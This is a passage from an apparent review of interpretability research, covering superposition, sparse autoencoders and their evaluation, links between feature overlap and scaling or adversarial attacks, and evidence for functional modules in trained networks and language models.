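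A higher level doesn't always include the lower ones. For example, a reconstruction might preserve a model's behaviour even though its directions differ from the model's. Superposition also requires that the directions overlap and that a decoder can still recover the features from them. Steering a model along one direction reveals little about how that direction overlaps with others.

Early evidence from single units shows why the levels matter. Gurnee and colleagues (2023, as described by Shi and colleagues) trained readouts that could use only a few units of Pythia, a family of open language models. In early layers, single units responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated phrases. Summing three such units separated one compound almost perfectly from the other word combinations tested. Gurnee and colleagues took this as a sign of superposition, but they didn't try to show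 that a layer held more features than units. In middle layers, they found units that detected French text. Silencing one such unit raised the loss by 8% in a 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The unit in the larger model carried information about French (level 1) but had little effect on the output (level 5).

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features lie along overlapping directions, researchers need a method that can return more directions than the layer has units. The most common one is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that they train on the activations of the first. For an activation x, it computes

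fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The weights eᵢ, called the encoder, decide how active entry i is. The directions dᵢ, called the decoder, rebuild the activation, and b and c are learned constants. In the standard version, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero. Researchers choose λ and the number of entries in advance. The method gives them a fixed dictionary of directions and, for each input, a short list of active entries with their strengths. Many researchers call the entries latents because it is an open question whether they match the model's features.

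The penalty helps find overlapping directions. Suppose the directions for French, dog and recipe are evenly spaced in a plane, with recipe at (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that contains the recipe direction can rebuild a recipe with one latent at strength 1, while one that contains only the two axes and their opposites needs two latents, at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, so its penalty is 1.37 times as large.

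But the same penalty can favour the wrong dictionary. If the French and recipe features have perpendicular directions and often occur together, the penalty on a French recipe is 2 with two separate latents but only 1.41 with one combined "French recipe" latent. In practice, a specific latent sometimes also represents a general feature, and the general feature's own latent then doesn't activate on inputs where it should. Researchers call this absorption.

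### The Claude 3 Sonnet study

The best-known application to a large model is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is a running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the latents were inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens, which left around 12 million in use.

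Templeton and colleagues tested four latents with simple interpretations, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 pieces of activating text for each latent matched its interpretation, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Text that strongly activated a latent matched very well, and text that weakly activated it matched less well. The bridge latent also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text, and it was the most active latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

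Those four were hand-picked, so the comparison of 100 random latents with 100 random units is more informative. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each, then used it to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the latents. Most latents also weren't copies of single units, since 82% of a random sample had no correlation above 0.3 with any unit in any earlier layer. The autoencoder therefore found meaningful directions that inspecting single units would have missed.

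Templeton and colleagues tested whether these directions affect behaviour by steering, which means fixing a latent at an artificial value while the model runs. When they set the bridge latent to ten times its normal maximum, the model's responses identified it as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another latent responded to many kinds of programming error, from misspelled variable names to division by zero. Raising it made the model predict an error message for correct code, and setting it to a large negative value made the model predict the output that faulty code would have given without the fault. A third latent responded to functions that perform addition. When they activated it on code that multiplied 1 by 2, the model output 3, with an explanation that the function returned a sum.

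These are level 5 results for these latents, and the programming examples are hard to dismiss as a general drift towards a topic. However, the interventions raised activations to several times their normal maximum, which may push the model into states that it never reaches by itself. An ablation test avoids this problem because it only removes existing activity. Given the text 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels', the two latents whose removal most reduced the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

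The study doesn't establish how many features the model has. A dictionary with more latents than dimensions isn't enough to show superposition, because the researchers set the number of latents before training. One "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest, so at least some of the growth came from splitting the same concept into narrower ones. The dictionaries were also incomplete. The model could list every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a dictionary would need around a billion live latents to have a separate one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. They also pointed out that a few broader latents can together specify a narrow concept, so the dictionary can still capture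 information about a concept that has no latent of its own.

### Do autoencoders recover the model's own features?

The most serious objection concerns level 3. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and sparsity target. When all features were equally common, one popular design explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 feature directions. In a more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four designs tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all very common ones.

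The 65% figure for Claude 3 Sonnet is therefore weak evidence that its latents are the right ones. But one design, TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input, recovered 99.9% of the equally common features and 43% in the harder version. Recovery is possible in principle, though researchers who don't know the true features can't tell from the reconstruction whether they have achieved it.

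Korznikov and colleagues then used real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They compared normal autoencoders with versions in which they fixed the encoder or decoder at random values, or let each decoder direction move only slightly from its random start. If the usual tests measure how well an autoencoder has learned the model's features, these restricted versions should do much worse.

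The handicapped versions often did nearly as well as the normal ones. In a test of how accurately written descriptions predict a latent's activity, they scored 0.87 and the normal versions 0.90. When the single best latent was used to classify texts by topic, language or sentiment, they scored 0.69 and the normal versions 0.72. In an editing test, researchers try, for example, to change the country that the model associates with Paris without changing the language. The handicapped versions scored 0.73 on this test and the normal ones 0.72. The classification result is probably due partly to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will match almost any topic by chance.

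These numbers need two qualifications. First, the slightly movable directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting point, which is a loose constraint. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, while two random directions in this layer of 2,304 units typically overlap by only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the decoder completely, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62 in another. Second, the encoder determines when a latent is active, so an autoencoder with a random decoder can still learn meaningful activity patterns. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on the description test. Training does appear to find something, but the standard scores don't distinguish it well from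 what a large random dictionary provides.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), cited by Korznikov and colleagues, also found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features when the random starting point of training, or seed, changes. If a model has far more features than a dictionary has room for, each run might find a different part of the true set. Even so, a single run isn't enough to determine which directions the model uses.

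The unexplained part of the activations is harder to judge because high variance doesn't necessarily mean high importance. Shi and colleagues cite an example from Braun and colleagues (2024) in which an ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents for the region around one high-variance direction, although disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. An autoencoder trained to preserve both the model's output and its later activations used two latents there. The unexplained 35% or less in the Claude study could therefore be mostly unimportant, or it could contain rare features that matter a great deal. A level 4 claim requires testing directly whether the model still behaves normally when it runs on the reconstructed activations.

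Defenders of the method have several replies. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method. Better designs reduce some of the failures. "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which train a series of nested dictionaries so that general latents must work without help from specific ones, cut one measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 on Gemma-2-2B. In a few case studies, Templeton and colleagues also found latents more useful than a simpler alternative, the difference between activations on the positive and negative examples used to find the latent. In most cases, steering along this difference failed to produce the expected change, even where steering with the latent succeeded.

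The most direct defence of autoencoders comes from a task where researchers already knew which properties mattered. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Makelov and colleagues (2025) of how the small model GPT-2 completes sentences with the name of the person who receives something. Makelov's team built a reference dictionary from the known properties and tested whether its reconstruction preserved the behaviour, whether removing that reconstruction destroyed the behaviour, and whether changing two latents could redirect the answer. Autoencoders trained on examples of this task came close to the reference. Those trained on general text did worse on every test, although they had also received less tuning. Autoencoders can apparently find useful and causally relevant directions under good conditions, but we can be much less sure that they do when trained on general text.

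### Does superposition explain why wider models do better?

Another line of evidence does not rely on autoencoders. The loss of language models falls along a fairly regular curve as the models get larger. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that this regularity comes partly from overlap between directions.

They used a version of the toy model in which some features occur more often than others, and adjusted how strongly training favoured superposition. If the model stores only the m most frequent features in its m units and ignores the rest, its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, that total is roughly proportional to 1/m^(α−1). With α = 1.2, doubling the number of units reduces the loss by only 13%.

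Under strong superposition the model stores all the features, and most of the loss comes from crosstalk. The error that one active feature causes in the reading of another is proportional to their squared overlap. With d features, the minimum total squared overlap is d(d − m)/m, and there are d(d − 1) ordered pairs, so the average is

(d − m) / (m(d − 1))

This is close to 1/m when features far outnumber units. The loss should therefore be proportional to 1/m whatever the exact feature frequencies, so doubling the width should halve it. In the experiments, this held unless the frequencies fell off very steeply. There were only about m²/2 best-stored features. When α was above about 1.5, the rarer features beyond that limit accounted for most of the loss, which then fell as 1/m^(2(α−1)).

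To compare this with real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. A model's output layer, called the language-model head, has one direction for every token. With more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, these directions have to overlap. Liu and colleagues examined four open families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap in the head fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the loss as

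L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ is the part that doesn't depend on model size, such as the uncertainty of language itself. The theory predicts a = 1, and the fit gave 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results for Chinchilla, another series of language models, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06. An exponent of 0.91 means that doubling the width removes about 47% of the size-dependent loss, where the theory predicts 50%.

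That is close, and the main alternative in their framework fits much worse. Token frequencies follow a power law with α near 1, so a model that stored only the most common tokens would improve very slowly with width. Real models clearly improve faster than that. In the toy model, stronger superposition also gave a lower loss at the same width.

A match between exponents is still weak evidence about the cause. Random vectors of equal length also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the pattern in the head shows that token directions are well spread out but doesn't require a more specific arrangement. Other theories also predict a loss proportional to 1/m, though Liu and colleagues argue that those theories apply when models have more capacity than they need. Wider models also tend to be deeper, and nobody knows how much of the improvement comes from depth. Liu and colleagues suggest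 that the contributions of width and depth may be about equal and fall at a similar rate, but they don't derive this. Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements also cover only the head, not the layers that do most of the model's computation.

The result is strong evidence that token directions overlap in the head, and it offers a plausible but unproven explanation of why loss falls with width. To reach level 6, researchers would have to use that explanation to predict what happens when they change the overlap without changing the width. Liu and colleagues see a hint of this in nGPT, which keeps weight vectors and activations at a fixed length and trains faster. But nGPT wasn't built as a controlled test of overlap, so the faster training could have other causes.

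### Evidence from adversarial attacks

If features overlap, an attacker should be able to exploit the crosstalk, as in the toy networks. Stevinson and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that the best attacks on small networks with a narrow layer followed the overlaps between class directions. When they made the layer as wide as the number of classes, the directions became perpendicular and all 1,000 attacks failed. In larger image classifiers, they found that attack patterns correlated more strongly with overlap in the output layer when the layer before it was narrower.

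Attempts to measure superposition in less controlled networks have given conflicting results. Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant image networks more accurately, which they interpreted as a sign of less superposition. Bereska and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features from how evenly activity spreads across autoencoder latents, and found that this number can rise as networks become more resistant to attack. Both measures depend on autoencoders, so neither is a reliable count of the model's features.

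### When the data relate the features

Some features share dimensions because they are related in the data, as the days of the week are, and not just to save space. Ivanov and colleagues call this structural interference, as opposed to incidental interference. A plain list of feature directions doesn't show which features are related in this way.

Ivanov and colleagues propose a way to recover such groups from a weight matrix W. The usual table of overlaps, WᵀW, depends on the order of the features, so groups that are obvious in one order look scrambled in another. The matrix WWᵀ does not depend on the order. Its eigenspaces divide the layer into perpendicular parts, and the share of a feature's squared length in each part shows which other features it can interfere with. Their proofs and experiments concern toy models, so they provide a way to look for structural overlap but do not establish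 how common it is in language models.

Overlap can reduce reconstruction error for correlated features even without sparsity or a non-linear decoder, which is consistent with the experiments by Prieto and colleagues. Suppose two features have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, and a single unit must store both. If the unit stores one of them exactly, a linear readout can use the correlation to estimate the other, which leaves 36% of that feature's variance unexplained. If the unit stores their sum, the readout leaves 10% of each feature's variance unexplained, so the total error is 20% of a single feature's variance instead of 36%. With uncorrelated features, the two arrangements give the same total error.

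Trained models show signs of such structure. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the latents closest to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge concerned San Francisco sights such as Alcatraz, with latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite somewhat further away. Templeton and colleagues found similar neighbourhoods around immunology and inner conflict. But some of this closeness may come from the autoencoder, since a dictionary that splits one feature into eleven latents will place them near one another.

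Stronger evidence comes from how language models represent days, months and years. According to Shi and colleagues, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that the models arrange each of these in a circle within a plane. When they replaced the activity in that plane with activity from another input, the model's answers changed on two tasks, which is level 5 evidence that the model uses the plane.

Whether this counts as superposition depends on how a feature is defined. If each day is a separate feature, seven features share two dimensions, but if position in the week is a single two-dimensional feature, nothing has to overlap. Researchers still dispute which description is right, because compressing correlated one-dimensional features can also produce a circle. An autoencoder can't settle this because it describes everything in terms of single directions. In a counting task, for instance, Gurnee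 and colleagues (2026) found a curved representation that the autoencoder's latents broke into separate pieces. The number of latents can then be much larger than the number of things the model represents.

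## Do trained networks contain modules?

Trained networks often contain groups of units that matter far more for some tasks than for others, but these groups overlap, and their boundaries depend partly on the search method. Some researchers cluster a network's connections without considering what the network does, which can reveal structural modules. Others look for functional modules, either by searching for the weights a task depends on or by ranking units by their importance to each task and comparing the rankings.

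### Clustering the connections

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a set of points joined by links. Each unit is a point, and the strength of the link between two units in neighbouring layers is the absolute value of the weight that connects them. They divided the units into 12 groups and scored the division with a measure called the normalized cut, or n-cut:

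n-cut = Σᵢ (weight of the links leaving group i) / (weight of all links of the units in group i, added up unit by unit)

A group whose units have a total link weight of 10, of which 2 leads outside, adds 0.2 to the n-cut. If no links crossed between groups, the n-cut would be 0. If links ran between units at random, about 11/12 of the link weight in each of the 12 groups would lead outside, giving an n-cut of about 11. Finding the best division would take too long, so Filan and colleagues used an approximation called spectral clustering, which places strongly linked units close together and then groups units by position.

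A network can get a low n-cut just because a few of its weights are large and the rest are small. To check for this, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered each shuffled network the same way. If the real network has a lower n-cut than the shuffled ones, the arrangement of its weights must be contributing to the clusters.

Small, fully connected image classifiers had n-cuts of 10.2–10.4 before training, and almost every training method lowered them. Pruning, which removed 90% of the weights, generally lowered the n-cut further. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, were also more clustered than their shuffled versions. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), found essentially no overlap between the n-cuts of networks trained with and without dropout.

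Results for convolutional networks, which are designed for images, were mixed. Pruning didn't make small ones more clustered than their shuffled versions, and medium-sized ones were usually more clustered only after both dropout and pruning. But all six larger networks, which other researchers had trained on ImageNet photographs, were more clustered than nearly all of 100 shuffled versions.

These comparisons show that the weights aren't arranged at random, but they don't show that the clusters do different jobs. Filan and colleagues looked for a link between clustering and function by training networks on pairs of small images placed side by side. In one version, the network had to add the two images' class numbers, so processing them separately would be useful. In the other, both images belonged to the same class and the network only had to identify that class. Networks trained on the addition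 task were more clustered relative to their shuffled versions, but they didn't have lower n-cuts. This only weakly supports the idea that clusters reflect a division of labour.

Béna and Goodman's experiment with two connected halves, described earlier, showed that a network's parts can be clearly separate in their wiring but have little or no specialization. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) reports similar findings across several variations of the architecture. It also reports that specialization changes over time, depending on when information passes between the parts and how much can pass. A fixed list of units may therefore be too simple a description of a module.

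### Finding the weights a task needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) identified modules by their function in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*. They trained a network, froze its weights and chose a narrower task, such as addition in a network that could both add and multiply. They then trained a mask that either keeps each weight or sets it to zero. The mask starts with a 90% chance of keeping each weight, and a penalty favors removing every weight that the narrower task doesn't need. The remaining weights are the module for that task. The mask can't adjust the size of a weight, because that could change what the network computes instead of isolating what it already does.

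Csordás and colleagues worked with weights rather than units because two tasks can pass through the same unit using different weights. In their view, units can simply carry signals, like wires. Researchers can also test directly whether a module is independent by inverting the mask, which removes the module but keeps the rest of the network, and seeing which abilities remain.

In the network that added and multiplied, the two operations used the same input and output units. Their masks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, so the hidden layers were somewhat specialized. When Csordás and colleagues applied the addition mask to a simple feedforward network, it tended to add even when the input specified multiplication.

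A good modular design should also reuse a module wherever the same function is needed. To test this, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to take four numbers and return two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each sum. One adder could have computed both sums, but the networks learned two. In a feedforward network, removing the weights needed for the first sum reduced accuracy on that sum to 20%, while accuracy on the second stayed at 94%. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, the figures were 2% and 100%. The need to compute both sums at once doesn't explain the second adder, because the feedforward network received only one pair of numbers at a time, and a recurrent network that also received one pair at a time gave similar results.

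Csordás and colleagues found a similar problem in networks that translated commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. After the networks had learned the full range of commands, they trained a mask on a set in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other actions also appeared in combinations. The mask removed almost half of the output-layer weights for "jump", and the remaining network did poorly on combinations that included it. If the network had used one general rule for combining actions, the mask should have kept the weights "jump" needed, so apparently some weights handled particular combinations.

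Image networks also had weights that mattered mainly for one class. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights for airplanes, the network misclassified airplanes as birds and ships, which often appear against a similar blue background. It lost little accuracy on other classes.

Masks need careful controls because a mask can select a subnetwork that performs well even in a network with random weights, as Béna and Goodman point out. They checked that their own masks worked much better on trained networks. The inverted masks used by Csordás and colleagues provide stronger evidence than a successful mask alone, since they test what the trained network loses without the module.

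### Specialized units in earlier networks

Studies of unit activity found specialization in several kinds of network. Han and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2019), who trained simple recurrent networks on many tasks (20, according to *A tale of two lexica*) and found that the networks developed groups of units that were each engaged in only one task.

*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* adapted Yang's measure to networks trained on 15 tasks. The adapted measure records how much each unit's activity varies with the stimulus during each phase of a task, such as seeing or remembering it, and units with similar profiles are grouped together. Dividing tasks into phases can reveal a computation that several tasks share. The networks did reuse such computations, so the failure to reuse an adder isn't a general rule.

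Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, found that networks trained only on faces were poor at recognizing objects, and networks trained only on objects were poor at recognizing faces. Networks trained on both tasks developed separate systems for them. The separation was incomplete. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages did more general visual processing and only the final stages were dedicated to faces. Networks trained on food or cars along with other objects separated the tasks less, according to a summary of a talk about the research published by World Wide.

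Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, extended this kind of analysis to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They found groups of units specialized in particular functions, and disturbing a group's activity significantly affected the function that group specialized in.

### How attribution patching works

The study by Han and colleagues, introduced earlier, is the most detailed study of modules in large language models. They looked for the units that matter for a task using attribution patching, which starts with pairs of problems that differ in one important detail. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", while "The key on the table" should continue with "is".

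The researchers run the model on both versions and record each unit's activation just before the answer. They also calculate a gradient for each unit, which estimates how much a small increase in the unit's activation would strengthen the model's preference for "are" over "is". The unit's score is

(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

Suppose a unit has an activation of 2 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its gradient is 0.4. Its score is (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A unit scores zero if its activation is the same in both versions or if it has no effect on the choice of verb.

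Attribution patching approximates the effect of replacing one unit's activation with its value from the other version. It scores all the units at once, whereas testing more than a million units individually would take an enormous number of runs. But it assumes that a unit's effect grows linearly, so it can misjudge a unit whose effect levels off. Han and colleagues therefore followed it with ablation experiments.

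### Six language models and 46 tasks

Han and colleagues studied six openly available models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. The 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning (such as whether an object floats or sinks) and social reasoning (such as how somebody feels after winning a competition). For each model, they used only problems that it answered correctly in both versions, and excluded tasks where it did so less than 60% of the time.

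They added up each unit's scores across all the problems in a task and selected the top 0.1% of units (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). To compare two tasks, they divided the number of units selected for both by the number selected for at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

If two lists are equally long, an overlap of 12.9% means that they share about 23% of their units, and 3.0% means about 6%. Even tasks in the same domain therefore have mostly different lists. Tasks in different domains still share far more units than they would by chance, since two random selections of 0.1% would have an overlap of only about 0.05%. Part of that excess probably arises because the important units for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers.

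In the ablation experiments, Han and colleagues changed the activations of units selected for one task while the model worked on another. They gave each unit its value from the alternative version of the second task's problem. For example, while the model calculated 132 − 129, they could give the units selected for multiplication their values from 130 − 129. If these units also matter for subtraction, the model's answer should move from 3 towards 1.

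Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were in different domains. The difference was significant in all six models. The results for each domain were less uniform:

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss within domain (points) | Accuracy loss in other domains (points) |
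|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The evidence is strongest for language and formal reasoning. For social reasoning, the ablation effect was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant. Formal reasoning dominates the average within-domain loss of 25.9 points because it supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations. The difference is still large if the four domains count equally, with an average loss of about 19 points within a domain and 2.4 points in the others.

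Han and colleagues also illustrated these losses in ordinary text by asking one model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Silencing language units left the physics correct but introduced grammatical errors, while silencing physical-reasoning units produced grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. For this example they silenced a much larger group, the top 5% of units for the domain.

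### Could the prompts explain the result?

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, so the models might seem modular just because the prompts are similar. Han and colleagues tested this by grouping the tasks by prompt similarity and comparing the groups with the four domains. They scored the match on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Grouping by shared units scored 0.78. The best grouping by prompts, which used a model trained to compare the meanings of sentences, scored 0.39, and grouping by shared words alone scored 0.12.

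Tasks in the same domain also shared more units than the similarity of their prompts could explain. However, the estimated effect of sharing a domain was much smaller after controlling for sentence meaning (0.14) than after controlling for simpler kinds of similarity (0.38–0.47). Similar meaning therefore probably explains some of the overlap, though not all of it. A shared format may also contribute, since seven of the nine physical tasks have the same layout, with two worked examples before the question.

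Another control used GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters. It got both versions of a problem right 77% of the time on language tasks, but only 3–9% of the time on the three kinds of reasoning. Its reasoning scores were below the 25% expected by chance because it tended to pick the same answer for both versions. The same analysis separated language from everything else in GPT-2 but did not clearly separate the kinds of reasoning. When Han and colleagues left out the language tasks, overlap within domains was only 1.57 times the overlap across them, a difference of borderline significance.

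The prompts and the method therefore don't produce the four groups automatically. Han and colleagues also conclude that the modular pattern depends on a model being able to solve the tasks. The comparison is less convincing evidence for this, because GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models. And if a model gives the same answer to both versions, attribution patching has little relevant difference to measure. A large model that fails at the same tasks would be a better comparison.

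### What the top 0.1% leaves out

Selecting only the top 0.1% of units leaves out many that contribute weakly to several tasks. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with other thresholds. The table shows overlaps averaged across all six models and accuracy losses for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Share of units selected | Overlap within domain | Overlap across domains | Accuracy loss within domain (points) | Accuracy loss across domains (points) |
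|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Overlap within domains remained significantly higher than overlap across them at every threshold, but the difference shrank as the lists grew. At 5%, overlap within domains was only 1.4 times the overlap across them. Han and colleagues note that larger lists overlap more by chance, but two random selections of 5% would overlap by 2.6%, so chance explains only part of the 10.2% overlap across domains. The models seem to have small groups of highly specialized units and many more units with mixed roles.

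The scoring method also misses many units that different tasks share. In the subtraction example, a unit that recognizes the minus sign may have the same activation for 132 − 129 and 130 − 129. It would then score zero even if the model couldn't subtract without it. Units that help the model read English would also score zero if the change in the problem didn't affect them. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small set of units that remain highly active across different tasks, and attribution patching could easily miss units like these. The small loss in reasoning after the ablation of language units therefore shows that a model can reason without the units that choose between "is" and "are", but not that reasoning is independent of language processing in general.

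Han and colleagues scored only the units in the model's feedforward layers, and only at the position just before the answer. Transformers also have attention layers, which move information between words in the text. Two tasks might use separate feedforward units but the same attention layers, or the reverse.

The size of the accuracy losses also depends on the type of ablation. Giving units their values from the alternative problem pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues also tried replacing activations with their average values, which removes information without supplying a wrong answer. In the Qwen model, this reduced the accuracy loss within formal reasoning from 32.9 to 8.0 points, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Losses were still larger within domains than across them, so the specialization didn't depend on one type of ablation. But the model could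 do most of these tasks reasonably well without the information in the selected units, so those units aren't a complete module for the task.

### Do the domains reflect the choice of tasks?

Han and colleagues took the four domains from neuroscience. They assigned each task to a domain according to which human brain network they expected it to use, though they acknowledge that many of these tasks haven't been tested in brains. When they grouped the tasks by shared units, they also fixed the number of groups at four. The result shows the four domains fit the data well, but it doesn't show that four is the right number of modules.

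The choice of tasks can also raise the overlap within a domain. Eight of the 20 formal tasks are basic arithmetic with two or three numbers, written as digits or words. We would expect these to share units even if arithmetic had little in common with logic or code. Han and colleagues found that even different types of task in the same domain, such as mathematics and code, shared more units than tasks from different domains, but a different mix of tasks would have changed the averages.

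Methods that don't start with human categories leave a similar choice to the researcher. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* divided a small model's units into a chosen number of modules. With 10 modules, one covered algorithmic programming in general. With 20, it split into narrower modules, including one for analysing and debugging code. Both divisions can be accurate at different levels of detail.

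Some categories that seem natural to people may have no dedicated units. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, studied three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured each unit's average activity in four domains and calculated each domain's share of the total. For a unit equally active in all four, each share would be 25%. When the domains were groups of academic subjects, such as biomedicine or the humanities, none of the 939,008 units had a share above 60% for any domain. Yet a linear readout could identify a question's subject from the activations more than 85% of the time.

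When the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of units passed the 60% mark. Silencing the 2% of units most selective for one domain greatly increased the model's loss on that domain and barely affected the others. In the largest model, silencing the Chinese units raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 more than silencing random units did, and the loss on English by only 0.013 more. For academic subjects, the damage was at most 2.4 times as large in the target subject as in the others. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as flat, but it may reflect weak specialization.

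This finding is compatible with that of Han and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. A unit might be equally active on average for questions about biology and law but affect the answer only in biology. Attribution patching could detect that difference, which a measure of average activity would miss. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss important units. Their paper is also an unreviewed preprint with some inconsistencies. For example, it reports the damage from silencing 2% of units as both 94% and 72% of the maximum.

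One of their results does support a grouping that Han and colleagues used. With the code-selective units silenced, the models' accuracy on mathematical word problems written in English fell by 16 to 24 points more than with random units silenced. In every model, the drop was also larger than with the English-selective units silenced. The test used only 150 problems, so the exact figures are uncertain. But it suggests that code and mathematics share important units, as they did in the formal-reasoning domain of the larger models, even when the mathematics is written in English.

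## What pressures make a network modular?

A network can reach a low loss without being modular. If a task has four independent parts, the early layers can mix the inputs in almost any way, as long as later layers undo the mixing. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, point out that modular solutions are a vanishingly small share of the networks that solve such a task, so something besides the loss has to favour them. Researchers have proposed changing goals, penalties on connections or activity, noise and scarce resources. Each has produced modules in small networks under some conditions, but nobody has shown which of them, if any, accounts for the specialized units in large language models.

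### Goals that change in parts

The best-known early experiments used simulated evolution instead of gradient descent. In 2005 Kashtan and Alon evolved logic circuits by making random changes and keeping the circuits that performed best. When the goal stayed fixed, the circuits were highly non-modular. According to *Evolution of Modularity*, an online summary of a chapter from Alon's textbook, modular circuits appeared when the goal changed every 20 generations, with only one or two of its parts replaced each time.

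Suppose a circuit must report whether exactly one of a and b is on and exactly one of c and d is on. Later, the "and" joining the two conditions becomes an "or". A circuit with one part for a and b and another for c and d only has to change the gate that combines them, while a circuit without this separation may have to change in many places. Kashtan and Alon concluded that repeated changes guide the population towards a region where good circuits for each goal lie close together, and that this region seems to consist of modular circuits. Evolution also reached a given level of performance much faster than it did with a fixed goal. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later suggested a mechanism for the speed-up, using a model simple enough to solve exactly (*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, 2009).

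The changes in goal also seem necessary to keep a circuit modular. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* notes that under a constant goal, even a circuit that starts out modular soon evolves connections that make it fitter and less modular. There is some support from biology, since bacteria in changing environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks than those in stable ones. But other differences between the bacteria could explain this correlation.

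The effect has been hard to reproduce in other models. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated gene networks whose targets alternated as hosts and parasites evolved against each other. Modularity didn't increase for any combination of parameters. The goals may have shared too few parts because the whole target alternated, but modularity also didn't increase when only half of the relevant genes took part in the contest.

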